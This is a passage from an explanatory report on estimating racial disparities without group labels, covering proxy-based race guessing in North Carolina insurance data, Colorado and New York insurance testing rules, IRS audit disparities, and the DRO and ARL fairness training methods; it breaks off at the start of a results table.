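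They also prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers are misclassified in each direction. They describe the flows between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but 140,072 voters were misclassified in one direction and 82,036 in the other. The gaps for all four minority groups shrank even though the condition was not met.

### Errors that follow the ZIP code

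The calculation so far assumes that misclassified people pay what is typical for their true group, but they often won't if the formula relies on addresses. A White person misclassified as Black is likely to live in a mostly Black area, and if insurers charge more there, that person pays more than most White customers. A Black person misclassified as White is likely to live in a mostly White area with lower premiums.

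In the invented example, suppose the 60 White customers misclassified as Black pay $130 on average and the 60 Black customers misclassified as White pay $90. Suppose also that the other customers' premiums change so that the true averages are still $100 and $120.

| Average premium | Black, guessed Black (140) | White, guessed Black (60) | White, guessed White (740) | Black, guessed White (60) | Estimated gap |
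|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to price | $120 | $100 | $100 | $120 | $12.50 |
| Errors follow the neighbourhood | $132.86 | $130 | $97.57 | $90 | $35 |

Both rows have the same true gap, $20, and the same confusion matrix, so an analyst who knew exactly how often the formula erred still couldn't tell whether the estimate was too low or too high.

The North Carolina data show both parts of this pattern. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had beyond its proportionate share, the formula's count of Black voters was a further 22 too high. For White voters the figure was 18. (The paper defines the miscount as true minus guessed, but its results match the voter totals only if the miscount is guessed minus true.) Allowing for family income, poverty and unemployment reduced these figures to 18 and 13. Black voters in ZIP codes with unusually many Black residents also had higher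 premiums than other Black voters, and White voters in unusually White ZIP codes had lower premiums than other White voters. After allowing for all this, the remaining miscounts were still correlated with premiums. The evidence for this is weaker, since there were only 100 ZIP codes and the result for Black voters is significant only at the 5% level.

### What the two sets of labels gave

The figures below are dollars a month above White drivers' premiums. The controls are age, gender, and the ZIP code's family income, poverty and unemployment.

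| Group | Stated race | Mixing alone | Guessed race | Stated race, with controls | Guessed race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

For Black drivers, mixing alone would have given an estimate of $1.71. The link between errors and neighbourhood doubled that, which made the final estimate 29% too high, or 31% with all the controls. The Hispanic estimate without controls was only 6% too low, because the neighbourhood effect happened to put back most of the dollar that mixing had taken off. With controls, the errors for the three groups other than Black drivers were 5% or less. Xin and colleagues describe the Asian estimates with controls as compressed, but their figures are almost identical under the two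 sets of labels.

The overstatement for Black drivers is probably due in good part to how the researchers built the data, which did not allow premiums to differ by race within a ZIP code. This is close to the case in the car-loan example where only the proxy mattered and race had no separate effect. Real premiums also depend on factors such as credit history, which may differ between Black and White neighbours. Where it does, mixing would matter more, and the estimate could easily be too low.

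The gaps are not evidence of unfair pricing either, even when measured by stated race, because the data do not include claims. The American Academy of Actuaries told Colorado's regulator in *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) that nobody can determine whether premiums are unfairly discriminatory without looking at losses.

### The tests proposed in Colorado

Insurance regulators have been planning to rely on this kind of regression. Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, or algorithms that draw on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other attributes. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if a group does disproportionately badly and losses and costs don't reasonably explain the full extent of it. The law does not require insurers to ask customers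 for any of these attributes.

The state's Division of Insurance therefore had to design a test that works without labels. According to *Protecting consumers* (2024), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, the Division accepted that BIFSG makes mistakes but considered it good enough for testing insurers' models. Until then, the Division had dealt only with race and ethnicity, because a method exists for guessing them from data insurers already hold. It had set no timetable for the other attributes.

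Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from September 2023, applies only to life insurers. Each year, an insurer that uses outside data would:

1. Guess every applicant's race with BIFSG, as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White.
2. Regress approvals, and separately the premium per $1,000 of cover, on the guessed groups. It may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
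3. Stop there unless a group differs from White applicants with a p-value below 0.05 and the difference is large enough. For approvals, that means a gap of at least five percentage points with White applicants. For premiums, it means a rate at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. If a group does differ that much, fit a fuller model with and without guessed race, and compare the coefficient on each item of outside data. Any item whose coefficient changes counts as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

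These triggers are only as reliable as the guesses of race. If the guesses shrank gaps as much as in the first invented example, the true gap in approvals would have to reach 8 points before the test showed a gap of 5. If they inflated gaps as much as they did for Black drivers in North Carolina, a true gap of 3.9 points would show up as 5. It's unclear which case is closer to life insurance, because its decisions and customers are different.

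Step 4 is harder to defend. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always moves the other coefficients a little, and the draft sets no minimum change, so an insurer could have to remedy almost any item of outside data even if the insurer knew everyone's true race. Xin and colleagues recommend using proxy-based tests as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. That fits their results fairly well, because premiums were higher for every minority group whether race was guessed or stated, so a regulator could have used guessed race to decide where to look. Guessed race was much less reliable for measuring the size of the gap for Black drivers, which a test with a pass mark depends on.

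Insurers and their advisers have also objected to the draft. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the law firm Debevoise repeats its earlier warning that BIFSG brings in "a significant error rate". Milliman reports complaints that the method is too rigid and could exclude better ones, and that the draft leaves unclear whether insurers should use the probabilities or only the most likely group. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative that, as Xin and colleagues describe it, allows other ways of guessing race and controls for the output of the insurer's own model. Because of that control, the test would miss any disparity that the model itself produces.

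The Colorado Division of Insurance has not adopted a testing rule. A separate governance regulation requires life insurers to describe their tests in an annual report. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused them from this for 2024 and 2025 but said it would expect the description after that. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a new version, issued on 10 June 2026, instead excuses life, car and health insurers until testing rules exist.

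Car insurers have had to follow the rest of the governance regulation since October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The Division was also preparing to collect car insurers' data in 2025 to help develop a testing rule for them. The American Academy of Actuaries suggested including guessed race only as an optional item, because few companies were likely to have it and some might not want to share it.

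### New York's looser approach

New York's Department of Financial Services set out its expectations in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on 11 July 2024. An insurer that wants to use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing must document a three-step assessment, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). The department encourages statistical tests but prescribes no method or threshold. As in Colorado, the regulator does not expect insurers to collect protected attributes for the assessment. They can use the data they have or infer the attributes by "accepted statistical methodologies", which could include BIFSG.

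This flexibility lets an insurer choose a better method than Colorado's draft would allow, but it also lets an insurer choose one that happens to give a reassuring answer. Willkie's *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) explains that insurers should also check whether the outside data acts as a proxy for a protected class, by measuring how closely the two are correlated. Using guessed race can distort that check, because a score that varies by neighbourhood will be correlated with a guess based partly on the neighbourhood, and may look more closely tied to race than it is.

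## Tax audits in the United States: a disparity bounded without knowing anyone's race

The analysts in the car-loan and insurance cases could not tell from guessed race alone whether their estimate of a gap was too large or too small. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) calculated two estimates, one that should be too low and one that should be too high, and reported the range between them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit, but the study found that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap is 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large for an agency that audits only 0.54% of returns.

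Tax returns are private, and the IRS keeps most of its selection methods secret. According to Stanford HAI (2023), researchers got access after a January 2021 executive order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on anonymised data covering 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. Elzayn and colleagues circulated their results in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published them in 2025.

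### A low estimate and a high one

The researchers estimated race with BIFSG, the formula from the North Carolina insurance study, using census block groups instead of ZIP codes. They had a usable first name, surname and address for 73% of returns and used fewer items for the rest. This gives a probability b that the filer is Black. B is 1 if the filer is Black, Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return, and D is the true gap in audit rates.

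One of their two estimates is the weighted estimator from the car-loan case. The other, the linear estimator, comes from fitting a straight line through the data:

Y = α + βb + error

The slope β is the predicted difference in audit rate between someone who is certainly Black (b = 1) and someone who certainly isn't (b = 0), and the linear estimator takes it as the gap. If the probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the people with b = 0.3 are Black, then in a large sample

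weighted estimate = D − E[ Cov(Y, B | b) ] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[ Cov(Y, b | B) ] / Var(b)

As in the car-loan case, the weighted estimate is exact if its covariance is zero and too low if it is positive. A positive covariance here means that the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same guessed probability of being Black. The linear estimate is exact if the covariance in its formula is zero and too high if that covariance is positive, which means that, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black.

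If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The linear estimate is the upper end if they are positive and the lower end if they are negative. If the covariances have opposite signs, the estimates are either both too high or both too low.

The example of the lender with 2,000 applicants, from the car-loan section, illustrates each case. Half of the applicants each have a 0.8 probability of being in group B, and the other half each have a 0.2 probability. The table uses rejections instead of approvals so that the gap is positive, as it is for audits.

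| What affects rejection | Rejected where b = 0.8 | Rejected where b = 0.2 | Weighted estimate | True gap | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | B 60%, A 40% | B 60%, A 40% | 7.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Proxy only | B 60%, A 60% | B 40%, A 40% | 12 | 12 | 33.3 |
| Both, against group B | B 60%, A 50% | B 50%, A 40% | 9.6 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Proxy against B, race in its favour | B 55%, A 65% | B 35%, A 45% | 8.4 | 2 | 23.3 |

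When only race matters, the weighted estimate is too small, as it was for approvals, while the linear estimate is exact. When only the proxy matters, the covariance between b and rejection within each race is 0.16 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.92 points. Dividing this by Var(b), which is 0.09, shows that the linear estimate is 21.3 points too high. The weighted estimate is exact. In the last row, the lender treats members of B better than their neighbours, but most members of B live where it rejects more people, so both estimates are far too high.

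An analyst who sees only the two estimates can't tell that the last row is different. With accurate probabilities, the weighted estimate equals the linear one multiplied by Var(b) / Var(B), here 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. The two therefore have the same sign, and the distance between them reflects how well the formula predicts race. Whether the true disparity lies between them depends entirely on the signs of the covariances, so near agreement between the estimates is no evidence that it does.

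### Checking the signs on people who stated their race

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married than others, and unmarried people may be more likely to be audited over a tax credit that requires them to show that a child lives with them. Names and addresses capture this difference only partly, so some link between race and audits should remain among people with the same guessed probability. Other research has found that Black Americans with distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, and the IRS audits poorer people more often over part of the income range.

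To test this, Treasury economists matched taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, which records self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47%, or about 2.5 million records. In the 1.6 million used for the test, both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the credit, with p-values below 0.01. Among people who did not claim it, the covariance in the linear formula was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for them. Their true gap in the North Carolina data was slightly larger than the estimate.

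The true gap for all matched taxpayers was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the country. Both figures fall within the national range of 0.81 to 1.34. People on a voter register may differ from other taxpayers in ways that reweighting does not correct, but the covariances were similar when the researchers matched taxpayers to six other states' registers.

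Allowing for uncertainty in the figures behind the race guesses widens the range to about 0.73 to 1.46 points, and guessing race from addresses alone gives 0.70 to 1.74. Both ranges are well above zero. The researchers still needed some true race labels to check the signs, but they did not need them for the whole country.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the signs

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021) had already derived bounds that hold whatever the covariances are. The bounds are the smallest and largest gaps possible under any assignment of outcomes to groups that fits the data.

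In the earlier lender example, when only race matters, an analyst would see 560 rejections among the applicants with b = 0.8, 800 of whom are in group B, and 440 among those with b = 0.2, 200 of whom are in group B. At one extreme, group B received all 560 rejections in the first set and 200 in the second, so its rejection rate was 76% and group A's was 24%. At the other extreme, group A received as many of the rejections as possible, so its rate was 64% and group B's was 36%. Group B's rejection rate could therefore be anywhere from 52 points higher than group A's to 28 points lower.

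Disparities in audits are even harder to bound because audits are rare. If 50 of 1,000 people with similar names and addresses are Black and the IRS audits five of the 1,000, all five could be Black, or none. Elzayn and colleagues could not tell from the assumption-free bounds even whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Their own range adds only an assumption about two signs, which accounts for nearly all of its extra precision.

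The same difficulty arises when the labels are in a separate dataset. In an example from *Beyond Internal Data*, a bank has its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census has people's occupations and ethnicities, so occupation links the two datasets. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of disparities compatible with both datasets always contained the true disparity. Across cases, the average of the range was correct on average, but its error in individual cases had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The tests used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

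### Surnames as an instrument

An analyst who wants one figure instead of a range must assume more. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposed BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), the surname-based correction mentioned in the car-loan section. The surname serves as an instrument, a variable related to the outcome only through race. Within one area g, for people with surname s,

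P(Y | g, s) = Σ over groups r of [ P(Y | r, g) × P(r | g, s) ]

The left side comes from the data and the last term from BISG. The unknowns are the rates P(Y | r, g), one for each racial group. Surnames far outnumber racial groups, so there are more than enough equations to solve for the rates.

Suppose that 80% of the people with one surname in a neighbourhood are Black, and that 5.6% of the people with that surname are audited. For another surname, the figures are 20% and 4.4%. If x is the audit rate for Black residents and y the rate for the others, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 5.6% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 4.4%, which gives x = 6% and y = 4%. This is the linear estimator applied inside a single area, where differences between neighbourhoods cannot distort it. Real areas contain few people with each surname, so solving the equations directly can produce impossible rates, such as negative ones. BIRDiE's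 Bayesian model rules these out, and one version also uses data from other areas to estimate each area's rates.

The researchers tested it on a million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The weighted estimator put the difference at 24.1 points, a thresholded one at 32.5 and BIRDiE at 48.5, about 80% closer to the truth than the weighted figure. (The 84% reported earlier is the largest improvement they found.)

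Besides discrimination by name, overly broad racial categories can break BIRDiE's assumption, because surnames may then be related to the outcome among people of the same race. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the Asian American average. Analysts can sort surnames by national origin and see whether the estimate changes, but the data cannot prove the assumption true. The assumption would be risky for audits because, even if the IRS ignores surnames, its choices depend on income and family circumstances, which may vary with surname within a racial group. The range from the weighted and linear estimators is less precise, but it can remain valid despite some of this variation, as long as the assumed signs are correct.

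### The role of a tax credit

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. If the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the IRS pays them the difference. In 2014, 19% of taxpayers claimed it, and it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of claimants by mail, and in two thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit is over. A claimant who doesn't reply generally loses the credit.

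In the table below, the first figure in each cell comes from the weighted estimator and the second from the linear one.

| Returns for 2014 | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, other taxpayers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24%, 1.71% | 0.43%, 0.36% | 0.81, 1.34 |
| EITC claimed | 2.99%, 3.73% | 1.04%, 0.85% | 1.95, 2.89 |
| EITC not claimed | 0.40%, 0.47% | 0.30%, 0.29% | 0.10, 0.18 |

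Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the racial gap in audit rates to the IRS auditing Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants, although other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%. They attribute only about a fifth of the gap to Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit, which earlier writers had suspected was the cause. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants.

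Almost all of the gap came from audits by mail. In-person audits were about equally common for both groups. The disparity was greatest among unmarried men who claimed both the credit and a dependant. Within that group, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

### What the selection algorithm was told to look for

An automated program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. It has no data on taxpayers' race, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause. A more natural explanation would be that Black claimants underreport more tax, by hiding income or claiming credits they aren't entitled to.

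Ordinary audits can't show whether differences in underreporting explain the disparity, because they cover only people the IRS chose to audit. The researchers therefore used 71,878 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which the IRS had conducted for research between 2010 and 2014. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but at every level of underreporting, their estimated audit rate was higher than that of other claimants.

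They then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulation ranked the claimants in the random sample by some measure and audited the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual rate for claimants. Some rankings used the true amounts, which only an audit can reveal, and others used a model's predictions from information the IRS has before an audit. The simulated audit rates for each racial group come from the weighted estimator.

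| Who gets audited | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual choices | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreporting, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the algorithm is designed to detect. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who are ineligible for refundable credits, and the IRS's actual audit selections closely resemble those of the model that predicts overclaimed credits. The IRS's algorithm is confidential, so the researchers could only imitate it closely, not test it directly, but the resemblance is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity.

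The two targets select different people because they detect different errors. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. This error appears on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest total underreporting comes mostly from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these owners are disproportionately not Black. Because the credit is capped but hidden income is not, the algorithm ranks these owners highest only when it counts all the tax they owe.

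Switching targets would also raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing such a return costs an average of $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants. In the simulations, the annual cost rose from $13 million to $134 million, while the underreported tax detected rose from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. The extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, even if the IRS failed to collect some of it. But the agency would need many more trained examiners or have to audit fewer claimants.

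The target explains only part of the gap. An algorithm that perfectly identified who had overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points, compared with the actual 1.95, so prediction errors probably contribute. One possible source of error is missing data in the birth records that the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are. The researchers found that the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, but they describe the evidence on prediction errors as suggestive.

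### What the IRS did about it

In May 2023, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. He added that the IRS had guessed taxpayers' race only to analyse past audits and would never use those guesses to choose whom to audit. In September, the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and three other credits. It had changed how its risk scores treat information about where children live and was testing two other selection methods.

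Another problem was the agency's use of old audits. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2024 that the IRS plans audits partly from past results, including cases it closed because the taxpayer never replied. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency could therefore target people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that, for one group of cases, the IRS had also stopped auditing a fixed number and begun choosing the most productive ones as returns arrived, because people who file late differ from those who file early.

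The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed these efforts in May 2025. Its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), confirms the cut in audits but concludes that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS had no results yet from its new selection models. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, presumably by guessing race again, since it has no labels. In mid-2026, GAO's recommendation that the IRS write guidance on using equity research when it plans audits was still open.

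By then the agency had far fewer people to carry out such plans. Its audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew, and new audits of individual returns dropped by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Taxgirl (2026) reports that audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000 in fiscal year 2024, then fell in 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) found that audits still fell mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

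Elzayn and colleagues' estimates stop at tax year 2018, so they cannot show whether the changes narrowed the gap. Fewer EITC audits should reduce the gap in percentage points. But if the IRS still chooses claimants the same way, Black claimants could remain about three or four times as likely as non-Black claimants to be audited.

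## Training a model with no group labels: two algorithms and their tests

In the car-loan, insurance and tax cases, analysts guessed people's race to measure a disparity that already existed. Two algorithms are meant to keep a model from producing such a disparity, without using group labels or guesses. If a model performs badly for some group, many of its largest errors should fall on that group's members. Training that concentrates on large errors should therefore help them, even if no one knows which group they belong to.

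The goal is the highest possible worst-group accuracy. Researchers call this max-min fairness, or Rawlsian fairness after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities should most benefit the worst-off. The method that Sagawa and colleagues used on celebrity photographs has the same goal but needs group labels.

### How ordinary training can drive a minority away

The first algorithm is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied to services such as speech recognition. The operators of these services often don't know their users' demographics. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss (a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are), tends to neglect small groups. Badly served users are then more likely to leave, and the next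 version of the model then learns from whoever stayed. If group k has λₖ users in round t, an average loss of Rₖ and bₖ new users per round, then

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

Even two groups that start at equal size can become unequal as a model is retrained. In a more concrete version of one of the paper's examples, a voice assistant needs a single setting for how long a silence must last before it responds. The best setting is one second for everyone in group A and two seconds for everyone in group B. With equal numbers in each group, ordinary training on squared errors gives 1.5 seconds. Suppose 37% of users stay at that level of error, and more stay when the error is smaller. If group A happens to become slightly larger, the setting moves towards one second, so more of A's users stay and more of B's leave. With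 the paper's retention function, A's lead grows by about 10% in the next round. This continues until the setting suits only group A.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

DRO replaces the average loss with the worst average loss over many reweighted versions of the population:

min over models of [ max over Q in B(P, r) of the expected loss under Q ]

P is the actual population. Q contains the same people, but some count for more and others for less. If q is the weight Q gives a person, with an average of 1, then the set B(P, r) contains every reweighting for which

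average of (q − 1)² ≤ r

Suppose group B is 20% of the population. If we give each of its members a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0, the reweighted average loss equals group B's average loss. The distance of this reweighting from P is 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4. If r is at least 4, the reweighting is in the set, so the worst average loss over the set is at least group B's. Reducing that worst average therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of group B and of every other group at least as large. The algorithm can do this without information about which reweighting matches a real group.

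It does need to know how small the smallest group might be. For a smallest share α, Hashimoto and colleagues set

r = (1/α − 1)²

which is 16 for a share of 20%, more than the 4 that the example requires. For a share of 1%, r is 9,801, and the set includes reweightings that put nearly all the weight on a tiny fraction of people. Protecting a smaller group therefore makes the result depend more on a few extreme cases.

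In practice, nobody has to search through the reweightings, because the worst average loss equals

min over η of [ C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η ]

Here (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a person's loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not, and C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. Training ignores everyone whose loss is below the cut-off η and gives extra weight to the largest losses.

### A real group or a recording error

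Suppose the voice assistant has 80 users in group A and 20 in group B. Ordinary training gives the average, 1.2 seconds, which is 0.2 seconds off for A and 0.8 seconds off for B. With the smallest group share set to 20%, DRO gives 1.5 seconds, which is 0.5 seconds off for both. This increases the error for A but reduces it for B, the worst-served group under ordinary training.

Now suppose one second suits all 100 users, but a faulty timer recorded two seconds for 20 of them. The data are the same as before, so both methods pick the same settings.

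| The 20 unusual records | Error with ordinary training (1.2 seconds) | Error with DRO (1.5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Come from a real group | 0.2 seconds for A, 0.8 for B | 0.5 seconds for both |
| Are recording errors | 0.2 seconds for everyone | 0.5 seconds for everyone |

In the second row, DRO makes the service worse for everyone to accommodate users who do not exist. Group labels would help distinguish the two situations. If all 20 unusual records came from one group, they would be more likely to reflect a real difference than if they were spread across both groups.

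Hashimoto and colleagues call it an open question whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data. Even with perfectly accurate data, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can fail by concentrating on the unluckiest members of a group that is well served on average. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the people it protects may not belong to the groups known to suffer discrimination.

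### The test on an autocomplete system

In a simulation with two groups, both started with similar, high accuracy under ordinary training, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions, five with ordinary training and five with DRO, on a collection of 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They had 1,000 online workers retype ten tweets each, either in African-American English or in Standard American English. The workers rated the software from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time.

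DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers were copying tweets assigned by the researchers, so the test measured how well the software handled a dialect rather than how its speakers would react. The researchers also estimated the groups used for scoring from the language of the tweets, because nobody had stated their race.

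### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing bad records by restricting which people could receive extra weight. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models in turn. The learner h predicts the outcome y from a person's features x. The adversary f sets each person's weight λ so as to make the learner's total loss as large as possible:

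min over h, max over f of Σ λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 + n × f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ over all people j of f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

There are n people, and f is between 0 and 1. The weights average 2, and none is below 1, so everyone still counts in training.

The adversary takes only features and outcomes as input, not each person's loss, so it can upweight only people whom those inputs distinguish. In the experiments it was a simple linear model, which can raise the weights of high earners who work part-time, for example, but cannot pick out scattered individuals. Lahoti and colleagues call the regions it can pick out "computationally identifiable". The adversary should mostly avoid upweighting recording errors spread at random, but it will still upweight errors that share some feature.

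The method therefore assumes that the badly served group can be located from features and outcomes. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

- Adult, with 40,701 people from a US census survey, where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000.
- LSAC, with 27,479 law students, where it predicts who will pass the bar exam.
- COMPAS, with 7,215 criminal defendants, where it predicts who will be arrested again within two years.

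A linear model guessed race correctly for 90% of people in Adult, 94% in LSAC and 61% in COMPAS. For sex, the figures were 84%, 58% and 78%. The paper concludes that the groups are easier to locate in Adult and LSAC than in COMPAS. The evidence for race is weak, however, because Adult is heavily White, and in a dataset where 90% of people were White, always guessing White would also be right 90% of the time.

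### The results by race and sex

Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data, trained each model, and tuned ARL's settings on overall performance. They then used the recorded labels to calculate the AUC separately for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table gives the lowest of the four AUCs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
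|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL improved the worst group's result by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, and raised the overall AUC on both by about a point. On COMPAS, the worst group's result fell by 1.6 points, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as no notable difference. DRO did badly on LSAC and COMPAS, probably because it gave too much weight to outliers, though these results come from Lahoti and colleagues, who invented ARL, a competing method.

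Black women in the Adult dataset gained the most. Their AUC rose from 0.875, the lowest of the four groups, to 0.942, the highest. White men's AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881, which made them the worst-served group. Which group counts as worst-served depends on the measure, and it need not be the group that discrimination law is meant to protect.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with groups. Only 23% of people in Adult earn over $50,000, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, including those the model already classified correctly. These weights correct for the rarity of the outcome, and an analyst could make that correction without an adversary. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) cites evidence that just balancing the outcomes can raise worst-group accuracy when group labels are missing.

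Group labels helped most where the groups were hard to locate. On COMPAS, an adversary that used recorded race and sex together with the outcome reached a worst-group AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.658 for standard ARL. On Adult, the two methods scored almost the same.

The researchers also tested the effect of wrongly recorded outcomes by randomly flipping a growing share of the outcomes in Adult. They set DRO to protect groups that make up at least 20% of the data. Both methods got worse for women as the errors increased. They performed about equally until 20% of outcomes were wrong, after which DRO's performance fell sharply. ARL's restriction on the weights therefore helped only when errors were very common.

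### Raising the worst group and closing the gap

Improving the worst group's accuracy and equalising rates between groups are separate goals. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in one group and from 70% to 75% in another, the worst group gains but the gap is still 20 points. Lowering the better group's accuracy would close the gap without helping anyone. Measuring AUC within each group can miss some disparities, because a model may rank people equally well inside both groups and still approve 60% of one and 20% of the other.

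Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, a method that uses true group labels to narrow gaps between groups. MinDiff reduced the gap in false-positive rates between men and women to between 2 and 5 points. But on Adult its worst-group AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.881 for ARL and 0.867 for ordinary training. On LSAC its worst-group AUC was slightly higher than ARL's, 0.805 against 0.798, so narrowing gaps between groups does not always conflict with improving results for the worst-off group.

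Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, tested ARL on the other goal. They used two datasets, Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and Bank, with age. The task in Bank is to predict whether a customer will open a deposit. They compared ARL with methods that had group labels for only a small part of the training data and guessed the rest from the other features. One of these methods, reweighting, gives each combination of group and outcome the total weight it would have if group and outcome were unrelated.

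The equalized-odds gap below is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. All gaps are in percentage points, and Ozdayi and colleagues calculated them with the true labels.

| Method | Labels used in training | Adult, equalized odds | Adult, favourable predictions | Bank, equalized odds | Bank, favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
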